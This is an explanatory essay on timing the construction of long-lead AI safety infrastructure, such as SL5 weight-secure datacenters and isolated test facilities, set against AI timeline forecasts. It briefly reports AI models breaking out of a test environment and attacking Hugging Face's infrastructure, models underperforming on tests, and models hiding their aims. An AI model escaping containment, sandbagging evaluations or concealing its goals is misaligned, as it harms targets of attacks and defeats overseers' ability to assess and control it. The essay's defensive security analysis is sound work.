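# When to build AI safety infrastructure that takes years, given uncertain AI timelines

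## What is long-lead safety infrastructure, and why is its timing hard?

Long-lead safety infrastructure is the part of AI safety that takes years to build. It includes guarded datacenters, isolated test sites, government-controlled computers, and the trained people and legal powers needed to run them. A company can rewrite a policy in a week, but laying a foundation, redesigning a chip or vetting several hundred engineers takes longer, often more than a year. The timing is hard because nobody knows when these facilities will become necessary. Credible forecasts for highly capable AI range from about a year to many decades, but builders have to start years ahead, so they must plan around some date despite the uncertainty.

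A weight-secure datacenter runs or trains AI models while protecting their weights from theft and sabotage. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Without such a datacenter, a hostile state could steal a leading model and use it however it liked. Thiergart (2025) added in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the developer's safety training. These datacenters may also matter for diplomacy, because inspectors checking how countries use their AI models would have to watch every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes confining the weights to a few well-secured sites as one promising way to make that possible.

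A secure evaluation facility is an isolated site where testers can probe a model's dangerous capabilities without risking outside systems or leaking secrets. Without one, a model under test may attack real targets. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). It is unclear from this incident whether containing them would have required a purpose-built site or only a better-configured network.

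Government test compute is computing power that a public body owns or has reserved for testing AI models. Without it, officials depend on what developers choose to tell them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says that developers have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, and that outside researchers often lack the computing resources to study models as the companies do.

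### The five security levels

The security a datacenter needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins.

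| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who spray crude attacks at everyone |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Skilled individuals, and strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Intelligence agencies able to mount over 100 such operations a year |
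| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

The scale defines a system at one of the four lower levels as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts behind the scale largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

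Physical security suits model weights because they are large files that a company can keep in one place. Research know-how is harder to protect because an engineer can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate set of security levels for it.

### Slow items and quick items

Lead time is the number of years between the decision to build a facility and the day it is ready for use. It varies greatly among safety measures, and the timing problem arises only for those with long lead times.

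RAND recommended urgent steps, most of which AI companies could complete within about a year if they prioritized them. These include gathering all copies of a model's weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, hardening the software through which staff use the model, and hiring outsiders to attack the company's defenses. Stopping the most capable states also requires special hardware that lets a model answer queries without exposing its weights, physical limits on how fast data can leave the building, and completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND suggested that such measures might take five years to develop and deploy.

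Buildings and their power supply take a long time to build. Money can speed them up to a degree, but it helps less with secure chips, staff vetting and new laws. In a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that chip designers need years to develop security features, and that customers who arrive after the design phase can no longer influence them. They also doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, which might require new legal authority. Thiergart has called American security clearances too slow for the AI industry. Getting new legal authority is also slow, because major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI capabilities as improving significantly from month to month.

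Measures that can be installed quickly don't pose the same timing problem. A company that lacks multifactor authentication, for example, can add it when the need appears. Lead times also affect the order of work. RAND usually advises organizations to finish one security level before paying for the next, because costs climb steeply. But if an organization must rise several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the measures with long lead times and start on them in parallel with the basics.

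The hard decisions concern items that are both slow and expensive. Some slow items, such as talking to chip designers early or drafting a law, cost little. But full-scale SL5 datacenters would cost tens of billions of dollars, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program.

### Too early and too late

A builder has to commit to the infrastructure one lead time before it is needed. Nobody knows when that will be, so the builder can commit too early or too late.

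A facility that opens too early ties up money that could have paid for other safety work. It also ages before it is needed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, includes an "obsolescence penalty" for companies that commit before a fast-moving technology has settled, and a smaller one for those that build in modules. The model covers office software and business processes, so its results do not transfer directly to physical facilities. But the same mechanism applies to them, probably more strongly, because a company can replace a program more easily than a building.

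The worst result of building too early is a facility with the wrong design. Regulators have already faced a milder version of this problem. Some tied their rules to the amount of computing used to train a model, and developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing when running them. A datacenter is harder to change than a legal threshold, and the specifications for an SL5 datacenter are still in flux. For instance, Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. The answer will help determine whether a developer can spread a training run over several secure sites or must fit it into one.

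A facility that opens too late may be worth little, because some costs and harms are irreversible, meaning nobody can undo them. For example, no one can recall a stolen model. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays little to run it. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million in computing, whereas RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

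A secure datacenter that opens after a theft still protects the next model, and that protection may be worth having if each model is much more powerful than the last. The case that lateness is ruinous is strongest if AI systems come to do most AI research, since a thief could then use the stolen model to build its successors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes a cross-industry project on SL5, states that on the default path this automation will likely arrive before SL5 does.

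Both building and waiting can therefore have irreversible consequences. Money spent on a specialized facility cannot be recovered if the need never comes, which is a reason to wait and learn more. But waiting also leaves more time for model weights to be stolen, and because that loss is permanent too, it is a reason to start. Standard investment theory bases its usual advice to wait on the first consideration, so applying that advice to safety infrastructure without the second would bias the decision toward delay.

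### Waiting is also a decision

When either choice could be wrong, governments and companies often prefer to wait until they know more. Whether waiting is safe depends on warning time, the time between a signal that a facility will be needed and the moment it is needed. The idea comes from defense planning. From the mid-1970s to 2020, Australian planners expected 10 to 15 years of warning before a serious threat, as The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* recounts. Intelligence analysts would notice conditions deteriorating, and the government would then expand the armed forces. A plan like this works if the warning time is longer than the lead time.

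Suppose instead that a secure datacenter takes four years to build, and that clear evidence of the need for it will come two years in advance. A government waits for the evidence and starts work the same day. If the need falls in 2030, the evidence appears in 2028 and the datacenter opens in 2032. If the need falls in 2045, the evidence appears in 2043 and the datacenter opens in 2047. In general, with lead time *L* and warning time *W*,

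delay = *L* − *W*

whenever *L* is the larger. The date of the need has dropped out of the formula. Someone who believes that powerful AI is decades away therefore gains nothing in punctuality by waiting for the signal. The government in this example will be two years late in every possible future in which the need arises at all.

Waiting could still be the right choice, because the facility may cost a great deal, the need may never come, and two years without protection may be tolerable. But a government that waits under these conditions is accepting the risk of those two years, even if it doesn't realize it.

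In 1919 the British cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, which assumed ten years' warning of a major war, and deep defense cuts followed. The government abandoned the rule in 1932, but British forces were still badly underprepared when war came seven years later. This was because rebuilding a military had proved far harder than shrinking it, as the head of the Australian Army (2026) recalled in a speech on the loss of warning time. The comparison is rough, since dropping a planning assumption is not the same as ordering ships and aircraft, but seven years was not enough for a country that had let its capacity run down.

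AI may give less notice than that. Current tests do not reliably reveal dangerous capabilities before a model's release, and some models have performed below their real ability when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that waiting for the risk of losing control over AI systems to become clear might not leave enough time to prepare, at least if progress is extremely rapid and models commonly hide their aims from their developers. It also noted that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialize. The 2026 edition calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act on thin evidence may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

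Some preparations largely avoid this timing problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments invest in technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, arguing that both are useful whether transformative AI (AI that changes society as a whole) arrives in 2030 or 2050. People who know how to test models can apply their skills to new kinds of model. The argument is weaker for a specialized building, which is more of a bet on one technical design.

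For the rest, the formula implies two remedies. One is to lengthen the warning, through better forecasts or an agreement among developers to slow down once the signal appears. The other is to shorten the remaining lead time, which is the time still needed after preparatory work is done. The Institute for Security and Technology wants American AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. A company that needed six months and had two years of warning would be ready a year and a half before the need arose. But most of the slow work would have to be done before any signal arrived, and little of it has been done so far. Nevo writes that if American security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

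How urgent that work is depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. These are best given as probability distributions, because a single best guess leaves out the chance that the need will arrive much earlier. For example, a planner whose best guess is 2040 may also think there is a one-in-five chance that a datacenter will be needed within four years. If the datacenter has a four-year lead time, then by that estimate there is a one-in-five chance that it would be too late even if work started today.

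## How uncertain are AI timelines, and will that change in time to help?

Many forecasters give ranges for AI timelines that span several decades. Since 2020, their central estimates have moved earlier and closer together, but no measurement available in late 2026 narrows the date to within the four or five years that the slowest facilities may take to build. The best measurements might give a year or two of notice.

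### What the forecasters expect

The philosopher Toby Ord collected several estimates of AI timelines in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay on planning under uncertainty. Each forecaster gives a probability distribution, and most are predicting different events.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have done so by then. His median is 2030. His 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10 percent chance that AI gets there earlier and a 10 percent chance that it gets there later.

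Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

The table adds figures from RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most valuable work.

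| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project (April 2026) | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (early 2026) | AGI by the site's own test, an easier one than many definitions | About 2033 |
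| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labor | 2116 |

The surveyed researchers put the last two events 69 years apart. Some of that gap may be the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but answers in such surveys also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

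Ord concludes that a planner should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines rather than pick a side, because well-informed people disagree and draw on evidence from different fields that no single person can weigh properly. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, and most of those people hold broad ranges themselves.

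The forecasters seem to disagree more than they do because they are answering different questions, so a planner who pooled the whole table would exaggerate the uncertainty about any one event. But they still disagree when the definitions match. RAND's forecasting review reports that people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

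### Why a single date misleads a planner

When Kokotajlo says "2030", he means that the event could come anywhere from next year to 25 years from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. A listener will probably take it to mean between 2029 and 2031. Ord splits the same distribution by American presidential term, with 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for all later terms together. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for a case that Kokotajlo thinks will probably not happen.

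A datacenter with a four-year lead time, begun in 2026, would open in 2030. Kokotajlo's median suggests that this would be just in time, and Ord's that it would be eight years early. Their full distributions show how uncertain that timing is. Kokotajlo's figures give roughly an even chance that the event comes before the datacenter opens, and a 24 percent chance that it comes after January 2037, when the building would be about seven years old. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so even a forecast with a late median leaves a serious risk that the datacenter would open too late.

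Single dates also do political damage. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many people took it as a firm prediction. Ord expects some of them to dismiss its concerns if 2027 passes uneventfully. That could weaken support for a half-built facility just when the risk it addresses is growing.

### The event that creates the need

The events in the table don't exactly match the one a builder cares about. RAND's forecasting review separates three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then companies use it widely; then it changes the economy or the balance of power. Labor policy can follow the third stage, but security has to be ready for the first because a thief can steal a model before any customer has used it.

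For SL5, the critical moment is probably when AI systems take over most AI research, because a theft would do the most damage then. The closest milestone in the table is the automated coder. Coding is only part of research, so this milestone comes before full automation, possibly well before. Even so, Ord's 2038 and Erdil's 2045 would be the wrong dates to plan SL5 around.

Test facilities are needed even sooner. RAND's review notes that dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology may appear before AGI, however AGI is defined. OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment by July 2026. An isolated test site is therefore arguably needed already, and the decision to build one depends little on AGI forecasts.

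Security can fall behind AI progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. In the scenario, the leading company had reached SL3, a security level that can withstand criminal groups and insiders, by mid-2026. The forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though they said the model weights alone might be better protected.

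All the group's forecasts since August describe what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A planner who expects regulation to slow development should move the dates later.

### Which way the forecasts have moved

Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. The median survey forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. The Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

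There is some reason to discount this. Forecasters have long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the 2023 forecast of 2047 fits that pattern, at 24 years. The Metaculus figure does not, since it fell from about 50 years away to about seven. The methods may also share errors, because forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles and respond to the same incentives.

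Forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo pushed his AGI estimate back from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. Then, in April 2026, he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group said AI coding had improved faster than expected. Its August forecasts were slightly earlier still. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

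The most striking results of the year came after that. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 it had set its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompany 42 percent of the results, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

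There is no record yet of how far these results moved the forecasts. The AI Futures Project had published no new timelines by late November, and the Metaculus figure dates from early in the year. The results should make estimates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. A computer can check a proof, whereas AI research also depends on slow experiments and on judgment about what to try. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The AI Futures Project's model uses coding speed, task length and revenue, so the mathematical results would affect its forecasts only through the forecasters' own adjustments.

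Experts have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30 percent. AI had solved one by September 2026. An experiment from 2021 to 2023 also found that both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. These errors concern capabilities in tests and do not show that forecasts of wider social change are also too late.

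### Has the uncertainty narrowed?

RAND's forecasting review finds that the spread between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed. Ord holds that the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, though he offers little argument for this. The two claims are compatible because experts' central estimates can converge while each expert's own range stays decades wide. RAND's review also expects the disagreement to last until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to.

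Some of the convergence is real, because between 2023 and Ord's essay Kokotajlo's distribution moved later and Erdil's moved earlier. But some of it may arise only because estimates got shorter. If one expert expects a need in 10 years and another in 40, and both halve their estimates, the gap between them falls from 30 years to 15. Yet the disagreement is now a bigger problem for a planner whose project takes five years. Taken at face value, both of the original estimates allowed the project to wait, but the first expert's new estimate of 5 years means starting at once.

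Forecasters are most likely to become sure of AI timelines in the cases where little time is left to build. A reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog whether a year of new evidence would shrink the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The reply was that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. Evidence for an early date makes forecasters more confident, while evidence for a late one spreads the remaining probability over more years.

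People may also disagree about what the evidence means when it comes. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that computer scientists once named the signs that would justify alarm, including AI agents breaking out of containment and machines solving Millennium problems. He writes that both have now happened, and that skeptics have responded by naming new signs.

Some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If they are right, RAND's review concludes, many preparations may not mature in time to be useful. The review therefore recommends starting immediately and putting quick measures first. The short timeline is also a reason to doubt that a facility that takes years to build, even if started now, would help in the earliest scenarios.

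### What could narrow the range years ahead

The most direct evidence would be a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to a version of this, the speedup that AI gives to programmers at the leading companies. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so the group tracks the speedup minus one and assumes, in its simplest model, that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. If the speedup is now *u*, the doubling time is *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of *U*, then

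months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speedup of 20. With these values, the formula gives May 2028, about 21 months after August 2026.

Nobody knows the present speedup well. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but they probably overestimated. Self-reports are a poor guide to speedup. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 percent faster. Another METR study found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR believes this result was biased downward because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. With all else unchanged, a speedup of 4 puts the automated coder in the autumn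 of 2027, and a speedup of 1.04 puts it in the spring of 2030.

Better measurement could therefore remove more than two years of uncertainty about this one milestone. But the method is too new to have a track record, and the forecasters have already lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of *AI 2027*. The companies hold the best data, such as records of which experiments AI agents ran and which code they wrote, so a government may not see this evidence when the companies do.

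Task length has a longer record. METR estimates the length of task that AI can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much larger jump, to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but it did not happen. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months.

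The trend in task length has continued roughly as predicted, though recent progress has been faster. But the trend doesn't show how long a task an AI must be able to finish to count as an automated coder. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one, at 80 percent reliability, because a new model impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change moves his forecast only about six months earlier. The deeper problem, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that perhaps no finite task length is enough to define an automated coder.

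Computing power is the steadiest of these trends but the least informative about when transformative AI will arrive. The computing used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The best-known model built on such trends is Ajeya Cotra's, which compares AI training with computation in biological brains. In 2020 it gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, and two years later about 2040. Other analysts used newer data in such models and got dates around 2030. The forecasts moved by decades because nobody knows how much computing transformative AI requires. A sustained slowdown in computing growth would still be useful evidence, because it would make the later dates more likely.

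In August, the group's three methods, based on coding speedup, revenue and task length, gave similar dates for the automated coder, which is mildly reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede they may have unconsciously leaned toward the answer they expected.

Even a clear signal might come too late for the slowest work. Suppose a government waits for proof that AI has doubled the speed of coding. On Kokotajlo's figures, it would then have 21 months before the automated coder arrives. RAND suggested that the hardest security measures might take five years, so the government would finish more than three years late. If the speedup grew at half the rate he expects, the government would have about 42 months and would still finish a year and a half late.

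## How long does it take to build a datacenter that can protect model weights?

RAND estimates five years for the hardest measures, but this is only a rough guide because nobody has publicly shown that a datacenter can protect a leading AI model from a top-priority state operation during training. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of this level of security, called SL5, by 2028 or 2029. A smaller facility that only runs finished models could probably open sooner.

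The most detailed public account of the work is the Task Force's draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 as version 0.1. It covers only the requirements that organizations must plan for years in advance and leaves the quicker ones to later versions. The draft gives no durations more exact than "years".

The attacker in the draft is an operation as capable as about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use access that a state has built up over decades. The main defender is an AI company close to fully automating its research. It has to protect its weights, its research methods, and the data that goes into and comes out of its models, and guard against sabotage as well as theft.

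### The network and the weight enclave

The SL5 network, where a company would develop and use its most sensitive models, has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are isolated areas for every system that directly handles those models' weights. The company trains and runs the models there, using only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers cannot write and try out code inside an enclave. Research experiments run elsewhere on the SL5 network.

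Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. This works because the weights are so large:

minimum time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ limit on outgoing data

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 trillion bits in total, and the datacenter's outgoing connection is limited to one million bits per second. A thief who used the whole connection without anyone noticing would need about 93 days to copy the weights. With a limit ten times lower, it would take about two and a half years. Compressing the weights first would reduce these times.

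The limit also slows legitimate work. At about four bytes per token, one million bits per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 600 streams of text at 50 tokens per second each. That would serve a small research staff but could be too little for a company running thousands of AI researchers, the case the standard is meant for. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. They have not yet set the limit.

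The enclave also affects where a company can build, because each one must fit inside a single facility and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network. Transfers that exceed the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. A company that spreads its training over several campuses would have to move it to one site or find a new way to train. The draft mentions one speculative method, in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. A company therefore needs to know how large its biggest training run will be before it chooses land and a power supply.

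### The building

Every computer on the SL5 network must be in a room that meets parts of ICD 705, the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, even where pipes and cables pass through. The room can have windows only where safety codes require them.

Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that a spy can use to reconstruct data. The room therefore needs radio shielding and equipment that stops signals from leaking out along power lines. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which lets through about one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

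Shielding takes time because much of it is part of the structure. The draft calls for builders to include it in the design from the start as far as practical, since adding it later could require opening the walls of a working datacenter. Shielded racks are easier to install afterward. Existing buildings may still be useful, and Nevo wants a feasibility study of whether government and commercial sites could be converted.

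The same building rules apply to any office where staff use the SL5 network, including offices in San Francisco. A company could avoid that by moving its engineers to the datacenter, but Thiergart doubts that many would agree to live in the desert.

### The chips

On an ordinary AI server, a host computer controls the AI chips and may be able to read their memory. A spy who takes over the host could then copy the weights. The draft requires chips that can block the host from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they exchange with each other, run only signed code, and resist physical tampering.

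Some of these features already exist. NVIDIA describes a system in which a model's owner sends the encrypted model to a customer's datacenter, and both sides can verify that the model is running in an approved environment. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's main processor, and that commercial chipmakers do not promise to stop physical attacks.

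The products that build on these features are at an early stage. The company OPAQUE has an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Experts also want a tamper-resistant hardware module made specially for weights, which still has to be designed and built. The module ranked eighth in importance in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what AI security most needs.

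Designers cannot add these features after tapeout, when the final design goes to the factory. The chips for a datacenter that opens in 2028 are probably already in design.

As a workaround that needs no help from the chipmaker, the company could allow only a small set of programs on its chips, after verifying that the programs cannot leak data alone or in combination. It is still unclear whether this is practical for real training runs.

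### The staff and the suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background form modeled on the one for American security clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level.

Only people vetted at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Every terminal on the SL5 network is in one of these rooms. Taken literally, these rules require every researcher who uses the network to have either top-level vetting or an escort, so a company might have to vet most of its research staff at that level rather than only the few people who guard the weights.

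A company can start vetting at once, but only with sources open to private employers. Laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. The draft also does not settle how to screen people who are not American citizens. This gap is serious because Thiergart estimates that they make up an extremely high share of the industry's technical staff.

The government could fill some of these gaps without a new law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the memorandum lists vetting as one form of help. It is unclear how many people the agencies could vet, or how quickly.

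The supply chain checks begin well before any hardware arrives. A company has to write security terms into its contracts and make sure subcontractors follow them. It then inspects important parts, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and checks a sample of AI chips before accepting them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Department of Commerce map these supply chains and discourage companies from buying Chinese components. Thiergart thinks there isn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so inspections and other safeguards would have to reduce the risk from foreign parts.

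Training data from outside can also carry hidden attacks. The draft requires companies to hold all such data in an isolated area until they have screened it. But according to the draft, the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers, and a full solution needs a research breakthrough. Nobody can predict when that will happen.

### Which part sets the pace?

Much of this work can happen at the same time, in which case the slowest task determines the finish date. If, for illustration, the building took three years, the chips four and the vetting two, a company that started all three together would finish in four years, while one that did them in turn would need nine. Starting every slow task early can therefore save years.

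The chips seem most likely to finish last. An AI company can spend more to put more crews on a building site, but chip design, tapeout and manufacture have to happen in order, and the company does not control the chipmaker's schedule. Vetting could take even longer if it requires a new law.

Waiting for grid power can delay any large datacenter. SL5 makes the problem worse because each enclave has to fit in one facility. A company that might have used spare power at several sites would need enough power for a whole training run at a single site.

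The chips probably set the finish date, but they are the easiest part to replace. A company could open the building with ordinary chips, accept that it falls short of SL5, and install better ones later. That would be expensive unless the first chips were due for replacement anyway. Early mistakes in the building are harder to fix, because a site that is too small cannot hold the training run and a building without shielding may need major reconstruction.

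### Does SL5 by 2028 or 2029 require starting now?

Thiergart and colleagues write that keeping the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". Their draft is based on nine months of workshops and research with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and datacenter operators. These people know the equipment and buildings well, so their view of which items are slow deserves weight. But the draft has no project schedule that readers could use to check the dates.

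The target seems to be based more on when companies will need SL5 than on how long it takes to build. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may be only one to two years from building its own successor. Thiergart had set a similar target in May 2025 of making SL5 possible within three years. At the time, Thiergart thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years and that the effort was already about three years late.

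The draft appeared in March 2026, three years and nine months before the target of the end of 2029. If the slowest item takes five years, as RAND suggested, work that began that month would finish in 2031, too late. If it takes two years, a company could have waited until the end of 2027 to start. Starting immediately is therefore both necessary and sufficient to meet the target only if the slowest item takes close to three years and nine months.

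RAND's five-year timeline would fit the target if the work had begun in 2024, when RAND called for investments "starting today". Some of that work has begun since then, but the hardest items are still in drafting and research.

Even so, uncertainty about the lead time is a reason to start early. A company that waits is relying on the work taking two years rather than five, and if it takes five, the company will find out too late to recover.

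The unsettled requirements are a better reason to wait, but mainly to delay construction. Anyone who started building from version 0.1 would have to guess at them. The draft leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how much shielding the racks need. It is also unclear whether separate secure areas can share power and cooling, and whether a company can meaningfully certify its own building.

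The building rules were still changing four months later. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists a Task Force talk on AI705, which adapts the ICD 705 rules to AI datacenters.

Talks with chip designers, early vetting and studies of possible sites can begin before most of these questions are answered. The case for starting that work now is strong, but the case for starting a full-scale building is much weaker until the specifications are settled.

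### Why running a model is easier to secure than training one

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that RAND says builders can implement today with proven technologies. That seems to conflict with Nevo's warning that the United States is still years away from such protection. Nevo also wrote that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of leading AI systems while defending them against the most capable states.

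These statements are about different things. RAND's design is for inference, or running a trained model. It splits the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Designers use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended.

In a March 2026 presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a RAND researcher and a consultant describe what this kind of security demands (Comer and Young, 2026). They choose fixed software, no networking and as few people on site as possible, and they assume that users can tolerate delays and interruptions. They think adding security controls to a general-purpose datacenter can provide only limited protection.

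Training conflicts with most of these choices:

| Feature | Highly secure facility for running models | Training a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Stays fixed | Engineers change it often |
| Data | Small, tightly controlled flows | Very large datasets from outside, and constant traffic between chips |
| Delays | Acceptable for some users | Leave expensive chips idle |
| Weights | Arrive once and stay the same | Change throughout the run |
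| People | Few on site | Engineers find faults and adjust the run |

Most of the gap between RAND's design and Nevo's warning probably comes from this difference. The rest comes from the word "today", which RAND uses to mean only that the technology exists. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, and a builder would still have to find a site, construct the facility and vet its staff.

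RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its limits make it impractical for general use. In May 2025, Thiergart had wondered whether companies could keep running models at SL5 at all. RAND concludes that they can, but only for these few purposes.

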